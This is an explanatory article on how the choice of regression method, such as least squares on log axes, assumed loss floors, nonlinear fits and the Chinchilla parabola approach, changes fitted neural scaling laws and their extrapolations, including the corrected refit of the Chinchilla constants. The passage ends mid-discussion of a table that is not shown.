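# How the choice of regression method changes neural scaling laws and their extrapolations

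## What is a scaling law, and what does a least-squares fit of one assume?

A neural scaling law is a formula that gives a neural network's loss, meaning its average prediction error, from the network's size and the amount of training data and computation. Most of these formulas are power laws or sums of power laws, and most of the research concerns large language models. Researchers train a series of small models, use regression to fit a formula to their losses, and extend the fitted curve to a much larger model. Two regression methods can give curves that nearly match for the small models but predict very different losses for the large one.

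### Training runs and what researchers record

A language model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the cycle repeats over billions of tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens, usually from text outside the training data. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%, since e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10.

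Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, C ≈ 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) obtained the factor of 6 by counting operations. Each token needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and about four on the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters.

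People predict large runs from small ones because large runs are expensive. When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Developers can usually train their largest models only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, so they have to choose model size and training length beforehand. People also use scaling laws to choose between optimisers, datasets and architectures, according to Choshen, Zhang and Andreas in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*.

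Extrapolating a fitted scaling law can work very well. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, part of the open Delphi suite, describes a preregistered forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. A law fitted to smaller models predicted its final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run.

### The power law and its two standard forms

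The simplest scaling law has one input. Let X stand for N, D or C, and let E be the floor, the loss that remains however large X becomes. Then

L − E = A / X^α

The left-hand side is the reducible loss. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(L − E) = ln A − α ln X

which is a straight line with slope −α. The reverse also holds, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out: if the reducible loss has a constant slope on logarithmic axes over some interval, it follows a power law there. Exponents in this field are small, so progress is expensive. With α = 0.15, a tenfold increase in X multiplies the reducible loss by 0.71, and halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much X.

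Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted power laws with no floor. For models limited only by size they found a loss proportional to N^−0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For models limited only by data the exponent was 0.095, and for the best use of a given amount of compute it was 0.050. They joined size and data in one formula:

L = [ (N₀/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D₀/D ]^α_D

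Here N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants, and D is the size of the dataset. The formula reduces to the law in N alone when data are unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law in D alone when the model is unlimited. The predicted loss approaches zero as N and D both grow. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their measurements, though they accepted that the curve must flatten eventually.

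Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and proposed a different formula, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model that they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The floor E represents the unpredictability of the text, the second term is the loss added by limiting the model to N parameters, and the third is the loss added by limiting training to D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats, most of which is the floor.

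The Chinchilla law also implies a scaling law for compute. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Across these optimal runs, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^−a, with a = αβ/(α + β). The published exponents give a ≈ 0.15.

The two formulas led to different advice. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each, and Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the Chinchilla form "arguably the most popular" and list Kaplan's among the common alternatives, along with a variant that raises the sum of the power-law terms to an additional fitted power.

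### Converting an error in loss into compute

Losses of large models differ by small amounts, and a prediction that misses by 1% sounds harmless. Restating the miss as compute gives a better idea of its size. Start from the compute law, L − E = K/C^a. Suppose that a run with compute C really reaches loss L, but the forecast was lower by ΔL. The compute C′ that would really produce the forecast loss satisfies

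(L − ΔL − E) / (L − E) = (C′/C)^−a

Taking logarithms gives ln(C′/C) = −(1/a) ln(1 − ΔL/(L − E)). Since ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x,

ln(C′/C) ≈ ΔL / (a(L − E))

This is the compute-equivalent error. With L = 2.3, E = 1.8 and a = 0.15, a 1% error in the loss is 0.023 nats, and 0.023 / (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.31, so C′ is about 1.36 times C. If the forecast loss was 1% too low, reaching it would take about 36% more compute. If it was 1% too high, the compute is divided by 1.36 instead. An error of 0.2%, the margin in the Delphi forecast, is equivalent to about 6% of compute with these values.

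An error in loss converts to a larger error in compute when the exponent is small or the loss is close to the floor. With L = 2.0 and everything else unchanged, the same 1% error in loss corresponds to nearly a doubling of compute. Since a and E are usually estimated in the fit, the compute-equivalent error is only as good as the fit. It is still the natural unit for comparing methods. Mlodozeniec and Frei, for instance, compare competing fits by the compute that each implies for a given loss.

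### Ordinary least squares

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the method of choosing the curve that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the data. Suppose that the floor is known and there are n runs. Write u for ln X and y for ln(L − E), with ū and ȳ for their averages. The best line then has slope

b = Σ(u_j − ū)(y_j − ȳ) / Σ(u_j − ū)²

and the estimated exponent is −b. Any prediction from this line is a weighted sum of the measured values. Lourie and colleagues give the weight of run j in a prediction at a scale u*:

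h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

They call this weight the leverage of the run. For example, a scaling ladder (a planned set of runs of increasing size) might have five runs, each using ten times the compute of the one before, and a target with 100 times the compute of the largest run. The weights, from smallest run to largest, are then −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If the reducible loss of the largest run comes out 5% too high, the forecast is also about 5% too high. The same error in the smallest run makes the forecast about 3% too low, and in the middle run it makes the forecast about 1% too high.

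Taking logarithms doesn't turn the Chinchilla law into a straight line, because the law is a sum of terms. *Nonlinear* least squares uses the same criterion as before, but a computer searches for the minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as choosing the five constants that make the squared differences between formula and data smallest. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, name least squares and BFGS, a general search algorithm, as the usual tools. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves used the logarithm of the loss and a criterion that gives large errors less weight than squaring does.

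### Five conditions, and how training data break them

OLS is appealing because, by the Gauss–Markov theorem, its estimate of a line has the smallest variance among all unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the data. The theorem assumes that the true relationship is a line, the inputs are exact, the noise has the same variance in every run, and the errors are uncorrelated across runs. In practice, it matters as much that no run is an extreme outlier.

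If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, more data won't correct the error. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss for a given compute did not fall on a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes. They fitted separate lines to the first, middle and final third of the points and got different lines, so very small models and larger ones led to different projections. They left the matter for future work. A wrong value for the floor also bends the line. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the symptom to look for is a pattern in the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. Residuals that are high at both ends and low in the middle suggest a bad formula, whereas noise would scatter them.

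OLS measures only vertical distances, so it assumes that N, D and C are exact and treats every gap between a point and the curve as an error in the loss. But N and C can be counted in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations of six of their models in detail, the totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.10 times the usual estimate of 6ND.

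If the noise is uneven, the fitted line is still right on average, but it is less precise than it could be, and the usual error bars are wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger residuals among runs of up to 10^21 FLOP than among bigger ones. Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at random and measured how often the resulting loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings did so, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Taking logarithms also changes how much each error counts, because it magnifies errors in small values. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that taking logarithms is very common, and they generally advise against it.

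The data points are often not independent, because training takes a lot of compute and one run can supply several of them. Lourie and colleagues trained each configuration once, saved eight checkpoints during the run, and finished a short final phase from each. The eight resulting losses share their hyperparameters and much of their training, so an unlucky configuration affects all eight. In one of their analyses, Hoffmann and colleagues read off the best model at 1,500 levels of compute along smoothed training curves, which gave them several times more points than they had models. A regression that treats such points as independent gives error bars that are too narrow. Losses from the middle of a run can also be too high, and Hoffmann and colleagues criticized earlier work by Kaplan's group for this. They argued that a model whose learning rate is still on a schedule for a much longer run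 does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, which makes training on less data look less effective than it is.

A single outlier can badly distort an OLS fit. A run that misses the curve by ten times as much as its neighbours adds 100 times as much to the sum of squares, and it also has high leverage if it lies at the end of the fitted range. Errors from poor tuning do not cancel out, because a bad learning rate can only raise the loss above what good tuning could reach. In their experiments, Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they searched 4 configurations per model size, and got an accurate one only when they searched 256. Many researchers delete suspect runs before fitting. Li and colleagues list groups that dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints, or models that did badly because they had too many parameters or made too many passes over the same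 data. Robust criteria reduce the influence of such runs without deleting them.

Readers often cannot check which of these conditions a published law depends on. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described their curve fitting and 19 shared analysis code. (One sentence of the survey gives the last figure as 19 of 42, apparently by mistake.) Seventeen released the scores or model checkpoints that another group would need to repeat the fit. Most of the papers that stated how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and a majority reported no meaningful test of the fitted law.

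## What goes wrong when a straight line is fitted to loss that has a floor?

The simplest way to fit a scaling law is to plot loss against scale on logarithmic axes and draw the best straight line. This works for a pure power law. If the loss has a floor, a straight line is the wrong shape, and its error grows the further it is extrapolated.

### The slope of total loss

Let the loss follow L = E + A·x^−a, where x stands for parameters, tokens or compute. The derivative dL/dx is −aA·x^(−a−1). Multiplying by x/L turns it into a slope on logarithmic axes, and since A·x^−a equals L − E,

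d ln L / d ln x = −a (L − E) / L

The slope of the total loss is therefore −a multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. When two thirds of the loss is floor, the slope is −a/3, and it keeps moving closer to zero as the loss approaches the floor. The reducible loss has a slope of −a throughout.

### A ladder with no noise

Suppose the true law is L = 1.8 + 2x^−0.15, and five runs at x = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 measure the loss without error. An OLS fit of ln L on ln x gives L ≈ 3.70·x^−0.054. The fitted exponent is about a third of the true 0.15, but R², the share of the variance in ln L that the line accounts for, is 0.98.

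| x | True loss | Loss on the line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.7% low |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 1.5% high |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.7% high |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 1.2% high |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.6% low |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.16 | 1.98 | 8% low |
| 10,000,000 (forecast) | 1.98 | 1.54 | 22% low |

The last forecast is below the floor of 1.8, so no amount of scale can reach it. The line crosses the floor at x ≈ 570,000, only 57 times the scale of the largest run. Even at x = 100,000, where the line predicts a loss of 1.98, it greatly underestimates the compute needed. Reaching that loss takes x ≈ 9.8 million, about 98 times as much.

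The high R² doesn't show that a straight line is the right formula, because loss falls steadily over the range of sizes and almost any falling curve would account for most of the variance. The errors do follow the pattern that a wrong formula produces, but they are under 3% and would be easy to miss with noisy runs or only three sizes.

### Why exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 are not rivals

Kaplan and colleagues reported a compute exponent of 0.050, and the constants that Hoffmann's group published imply about 0.15. Most of this threefold gap arises because the smaller number is a slope of total loss and the larger one is a slope of reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.15 and Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, the slope of total loss is 0.05 where the total loss is about 2.5 nats. The comparison is only rough, since the groups used different text, tokenisers and training recipes. The two laws' predictions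 differ much more for runs far beyond the data, where Hoffmann's curve flattens and Kaplan's does not.

A single paper may fit some losses with a floor and others without one. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted a power law plus a constant floor to models of images, video and mathematics, with compute exponents from 0.10 to 0.19. For language it listed an exponent of 0.048 with no floor, because even the largest models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of one. In models trained on images and captions together, the exponent for model size was about 0.04 on the text, fitted without a floor, and about 0.15 on the images, fitted with one. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between text and images, but omitting the floor would by itself lower the text exponent.

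In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against model size with and without a floor, changing only the formula. The losses came from six models in Pythia, a public family of language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. The researchers advise against fitting straight lines to logarithmic plots of loss, since an accurate fit should be curved.

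### Why small runs say little about the floor

Subtracting the floor E and fitting a line to ln(L − E) would avoid this problem, but E has to be estimated because no run reaches it. The largest run in the ladder above is still 0.50 nats above the floor, and getting within 0.1 nats would take x ≈ 470 million, 47,000 times the largest run's x.

The floor has to come from the bend in the curve instead. Measure u = ln x from the middle of the ladder. A shallow power law is then approximately

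E + A·e^(−au) ≈ (E + A) − aA·u + ½a²A·u²

The data determine the curve's level, slope and bend. Dividing the bend (a²A) by the slope (aA) gives the exponent, dividing the slope by the exponent gives A, and subtracting A from the level gives the floor. The bend is the smallest and least certain of the three measurements, and any error in it carries over to the exponent, A and the floor. In the ladder, estimating the bend 10% too low moves the exponent from 0.15 to 0.135 and the floor from 1.80 to 1.69.

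So a floor that is too low goes with an exponent that is too low, and the two errors nearly cancel within the range of the data. Here are OLS fits to the same five perfect losses with different assumed floors:

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | R² of the line | Largest error on the five runs | Forecast at x = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.984 | 2.7% | 1.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.124 | 0.9988 | 0.9% | 1.89 |
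| 1.7 | 0.136 | 0.9996 | 0.5% | 1.93 |
| 1.8 (true) | 0.150 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 1.9 | 0.168 | 0.9994 | 0.7% | 2.03 |

Fits with floors of 1.7 and 1.9 both match the runs to within 1%, and their forecasts miss by only 0.05 nats. But reaching the loss forecast with the 1.7 floor would take seven times the compute assumed in the forecast, and reaching the loss forecast with the 1.9 floor would take a fifth of it.

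Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. They trained transformers of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and fitted L = E + K/C^a with several different upper limits on the floor. A tight limit gave a floor of 0.013 nats and an exponent of 0.048, close to the Kaplan group's figure. The loosest limits gave a floor of 1.05 and an exponent of 0.074. They concluded that the data do not determine the exponent of a single power law, and added a second power-law term, so that one describes the early steep part of the curve and the other the later gradual part. This raised R² from 0.997 to 0.9999, with exponents of about 0.2 and 0.03 and a floor of 0.106.

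That floor of 0.106 nats is hard to accept as a property of text, because it would mean that an ideal model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 90%. It is better to treat it as a constant that makes the curve fit over the measured range. The three formulas agree to within about 0.03 nats at the largest run, but at 1,000 times its compute they predict losses of roughly 1.8 nats (floor near zero), 1.9 (floor of 1.05) and 2.0 (two power laws).

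Kaplan's group tried to locate the floor another way, using a contradiction between their own scaling laws at large scale. Their rule for allocating compute increased the data so slowly that, under the data-limited law, loss could fall only as C^−0.03, where C is compute. Their compute law had loss falling as C^−0.05. The two curves met at about 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats, and they conjectured that this loss might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The argument also depends on their allocation rule, which Hoffmann's group later overturned.

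Zhao and Ren note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the amplitude and the exponent. They illustrate how a forecast's error band widens with distance from the pilot runs, but they hold the floor fixed. The band would be wider if it included uncertainty in the floor.

### Laws in which size and data interact

The Chinchilla law has the floor that a straight line lacks, but it also assumes that the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β add. Under that assumption, doubling the training tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one, and the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere, whatever the constants.

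In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of model size and data on loss simply add, without assuming a particular scaling law. They fitted local polynomials to a grid of measured losses and estimated the mixed derivative from them. It was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, so larger models generally gain more from extra data. The Chinchilla law's errors formed a saddle, growing towards the corners where size and data were most out of balance. Barkeshli and colleagues found similar evidence when they refitted Hoffmann's runs one model size at a time. The data exponent, which the additive law holds constant, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across sizes.

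The "Skaling" law adds one constant, an outer exponent k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The new law is the Chinchilla law when k = 1 and Kaplan's formula when E = 0 and β = 1. Its mixed derivative is proportional to k(k − 1), so it is negative when k is between 0 and 1. Videau and colleagues found k between 0.31 and 0.45 on two grids of runs, where the new law also predicted held-out runs more accurately than the Chinchilla law. They found k between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of code models and on Hoffmann's runs, where the Chinchilla law was nearly adequate.

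The extra constant makes the floor harder to estimate. On one grid the fitted floor fell from 0.45 under the Chinchilla law to 0.03 under Skaling, and on the other from 1.75 to 1.14. When k is below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale, which can look like the flattening that a floor produces in the additive law. Videau and colleagues do not believe that the floor has vanished. They say that none of their runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off, so the data cannot show how much of the loss is constant and how much is still slowly falling.

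For a fixed compute budget, the outer power k does not change which N and D give the lowest loss, because raising positive quantities to a positive power preserves their order. The formula for the best allocation is therefore the same as Chinchilla's, but the compute exponent becomes k·αβ/(α + β). With the fitted constants, that exponent also falls, from 0.13 to 0.07 on the first grid and from 0.16 to 0.10 on the second. As in the five-run ladder, a lower floor goes with a lower exponent.

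The Farseer law takes a more flexible approach. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and let the data term itself depend on model size:

L = G(N) + B(N)·D^−A(N)

Each of the three functions has the form exp(c·N^p + d) with its own c, p and d, for nine constants in total. G(N) is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, so it includes both the floor and the extra loss due to the model's finite size. The Chinchilla law uses the same data coefficient and exponent for every model size, so it describes an average model and fits worst at the smallest and largest sizes.

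To avoid estimating the floor at the start, they subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens for each model size. This cancels everything that does not depend on D and leaves a pure power law in D, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The same method works on the five-run ladder, where the successive differences are 0.584, 0.414, 0.293 and 0.207. Each is 0.708 times the one before, which gives an exponent of exactly 0.15. However, the differences are sensitive to noise. At x = 10,000, a step of √2 lowers the ladder's loss by only 0.025 nats. If each loss had a random error of 0.5%, the error in the difference would be more than half as large as the difference.

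Bryant and Liu, at the company Arena Physica, were concerned with the other end of the curve. As data shrink towards zero, the Chinchilla law predicts infinite loss, though a model that has learned nothing can simply guess uniformly. In Bryant and Liu (2026), *Practical Scaling Laws*, the loss runs between the floor and this baseline L₀, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens):

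L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

T is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct tokens. The last term grows with model size, so the law can represent overfitting, in which a large model does worse because it memorises a small dataset. When h is small and no text repeats, the formula is approximately the Chinchilla law. When h is large, the curve bends for a reason unrelated to the floor, so very small runs can distort a fit even if its floor is right.

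These choices can reverse practical advice. Li, Zheng and colleagues concluded from their law that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. On the same family of runs, Videau and colleagues found that it falls, both under Skaling and in estimates that used no scaling law. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, their Chinchilla fit gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling gives 20 to 40. On their second grid, however, Skaling implied a rising ratio. The direction depends on the data and the training recipe as well as the formula, so it would be unwise to apply any of these ratios to a new model family.

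### Why better treatment of noise does not help

The five-run ladder contains no noise, no error in x and no failed run, so the usual refinements of OLS have nothing to correct. Minimising absolute instead of squared distances, a standard defence against outliers, gives an exponent of 0.054 again and a forecast loss of 1.53 at x = 10^7. Giving all the weight to the two largest runs improves the forecast to 1.78, which is still below the floor.

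Some refinements to the regression can make the forecast worse. Random error in the inputs flattens a fitted slope, so correcting for it makes the line steeper and would push this forecast further below the floor. The largest run lies above the line because the curve is flattening, so an outlier rule that discounts points far from the line will discount the run with the most information about the floor. It makes sense to compare several formulas for the loss curve before choosing how to treat the noise.

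## Why did the same Chinchilla runs give two different laws?

Two groups can use the same formula, training runs and fitting criterion and still publish different scaling laws, because a computer has to search for the best-fitting constants and may not find them. This happened with the Chinchilla law. The constants that Hoffmann's group published in 2022 were not the best fit to its own runs, and other researchers built on them for two years.

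In the original paper, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between parameters and tokens, and the results differed. They read the best model at each level of compute off their training curves, fitted parabolas to groups of models trained with equal compute, and fitted all five constants of L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β directly to the losses. Each method gives an exponent a, such that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a). The training curves gave a = 0.50, the parabolas 0.49 and the direct fit 0.46. For the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, the training curves put the best model at about 67 billion parameters and the direct fit at 40 billion. Hoffmann's group attributed the difference to the fitting criterion, which discounted the small runs as outliers, so the fit depended mainly on large runs,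 where the best model size seemed to grow more slowly.

### Rebuilding the runs from a figure

The Chinchilla paper showed its runs as coloured dots in a scatter plot. Each dot's position gives the model's size (N) and training compute (C), and its colour gives the loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered these values by converting the figure to a vector file, which stores the exact coordinates and colour of every dot, and matching the colours to the figure's key. The token count (D) follows from C ≈ 6ND.

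The recovered data are approximate. The key has 256 colours for losses between 2 and 5 nats, so neighbouring colours are about 0.4% apart in loss. The axis for model size has no tick marks, so they assumed that each label was level with its value. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs and set aside five that had very few tokens for their size.

They then repeated the direct fit using the published recipe. It applies the Huber loss to z, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss, which is roughly the fractional error. Each run contributes z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001, so errors above 0.1% count roughly in proportion to their size. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, the recipe starts it from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

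| | Published, as printed | Published, before rounding | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Log-likelihood of the 240 runs | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | 93 | 59 | 18 |

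The log-likelihood measures how probable the fit makes the observed losses, and higher is better. The last two rows come from putting each set of constants into the law and its condition for the best split at Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The refit hardly changed the size term, but it raised the floor and the data exponent by about four standard errors each, and the compute exponent of the reducible loss from 0.155 to 0.178. As with the five-run ladder, the two laws diverge only beyond the range of the data. At 10^26 FLOP, with the best split of compute between model size and data under each law, the unrounded published constants give a loss of 1.79 and the refitted ones give 1.88. The refitted floor is 1.82, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute can bring the loss down to the published law's prediction.

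### Two missing digits

The Chinchilla paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its downloadable source file gave 0.2849. The rounding matters because β multiplies ln D, which is about 25 for 100 billion tokens. Lowering β by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by e^(0.0049 × 25.3) ≈ 1.13, so a term of 0.30 nats becomes 0.34. This is an error of nearly 2% in a total loss of about 2.2 nats, equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about 1.6.

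A law with β = 0.28 could fit the runs reasonably well with a smaller B, but the printed constants combine β = 0.28 with a B fitted for β = 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit was closer than the printed law on 90% of the runs. Restoring the missing digits recovers 276 of the 318 units of log-likelihood that separate the printed law from the refit.

### A search that stopped early

The remaining gap of 42 units looks small on a plot, but a likelihood-ratio test gives a probability of about 10^−16 for a gap that size if the unrounded constants were right. After the first version of the refit appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained that the gap arose because the group had averaged the Huber loss over the runs when it should have summed it.

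Averaging the losses instead of summing them doesn't change the best-fitting constants, since dividing a function by a fixed number doesn't move its minimum. But it does affect the search program, L-BFGS-B, which stops when the slope of the criterion, or the gain from the latest step, falls below a fixed tolerance. Averaging divides both by the number of runs, and they were already tiny. A run that misses by 1% adds 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005), or about 0.00001, to the total. With 400 such runs, the sum is about 0.004, while the average is still 0.00001. With the average, the program therefore stopped while the constants were still well short of their best values.

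B was likely to be one of the constants the search failed to fit well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the sum of squared errors curves in each direction around the best fit to a synthetic ladder. The steepest direction was about 350 billion times as curved as the flattest. The steep directions were mostly the exponents, and the two flattest were almost entirely A and B. A search can therefore meet its stopping rule once the exponents have settled, even if A and B have barely moved. The exponents are then the best ones only for the wrong values of A and B.

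Using many starting points does not fix this, because every search can stop early. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points on four published ladders and compared the results with the true minimum, which they bracketed with a slower method that rules out whole regions of constants at a time. The standard fits were 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the runs for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, a grid of only 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei define the criterion as an average and leave the program's settings at their defaults, so some of the gap may come from the same early stop. Even a search that reaches the minimum can leave the forecast uncertain, since quite different constants may fit nearly as well.

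### What the errors did to the advice

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the published law and about 20 under their refit. Chinchilla itself had 20. The best ratio changes with compute when α and β differ. At Chinchilla's compute, it is 18 with the refitted constants. The early stop roughly tripled it to 59, and rounding then raised it to 93.

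A threefold error in the ratio raises the loss only slightly, because the loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and tokens. If the refitted law is correct, a developer who followed the unrounded published law at Chinchilla's compute would have trained a model with 41 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Its loss would have been only 0.003 nats above the best attainable, which is equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute.

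Stopping early also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann's group drew 80% of the runs at random, refitted the law, and repeated this 100 times. The middle 80% of the resulting values of a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Each refit had also stopped early, close to its starting point, so the values could hardly differ. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 resampled fits to convergence and found a standard error of 0.018, which makes the 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published one would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

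The published intervals were also inconsistent with each other. The exponents for model size and tokens must add up to 1 in every refit, so an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for model size requires 0.545 to 0.546 for tokens. The paper gave 0.542 to 0.543.

With the error corrected, the direct fit gives a = 0.51, and its interval overlaps those of the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the disagreement as resolved by this correction and finds that the compute-optimal advice holds up under further perturbations. The refit is still imprecise for larger runs. At 10^26 FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues consider any ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

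By then, other work had relied on the old constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list examples in a summary on Epoch AI's website, including Sardana and colleagues' study of how to choose model size when accounting for both training and serving costs, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, and a widely read blog post about running out of text. Epoch's own researchers had used the constants to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers. Studies like these need the whole law, not only the best split, so the other two methods' agreement on the split did not protect them.

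### The parabola shortcut

Many developers avoid the five-constant search by using the parabola method, which the Chinchilla paper called Approach 2. Czech and colleagues, most of them at the Open Athena AI Foundation, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. It has three steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets (Hoffmann's group used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP), and at each one train models of different sizes, giving small models more tokens and large models fewer so that 6ND stays fixed.
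2. At each budget, fit a parabola to the loss as a function of ln N, and take the lowest point as the best model size N*.
3. Fit a straight line to ln N* against ln C. The slope is a, and extending the line gives the best size for a larger budget.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary least squares, so there is no search to stop early. The method doesn't estimate the floor or the other constants, though, and the curve it fits isn't a parabola. Write w for ln(N/N*). At fixed compute, multiplying N by e^w divides D by e^w, so the Chinchilla law becomes

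L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

Here P and Q are the size term and the data term at the best split, where αP = βQ. Expanding in powers of w gives

L ≈ L* + ½αP(α + β)·w²·[1 − (α − β)w/3]

where L* is the lowest loss. The correction in the brackets vanishes when α = β. When α is larger, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for models that are too large, and the fitted parabola has its lowest point on the shallow side, at too large a model. For 15 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between N*/k and kN*, the error in ln N* is about 0.114(α − β)(ln k)². With α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and k = 16 this comes to 0.053, which means about 5% too few tokens. Czech and colleagues found 5.1% in a simulation with no noise.

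This error is the same at every budget, so it shifts the line in step 3 without changing its slope and does not grow with extrapolation. Badly placed model sizes can do more harm. N* is unknown before the experiment, and if the sizes are further off-centre at large budgets than at small ones, the slope changes too. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the web version of the analysis, gives the error in the best token count at 10^24 FLOP, extrapolated from noise-free runs of 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. In the "drifting" columns, the centre of the sampled range moves from the true best token count at the smallest budget to three times that count at the largest.

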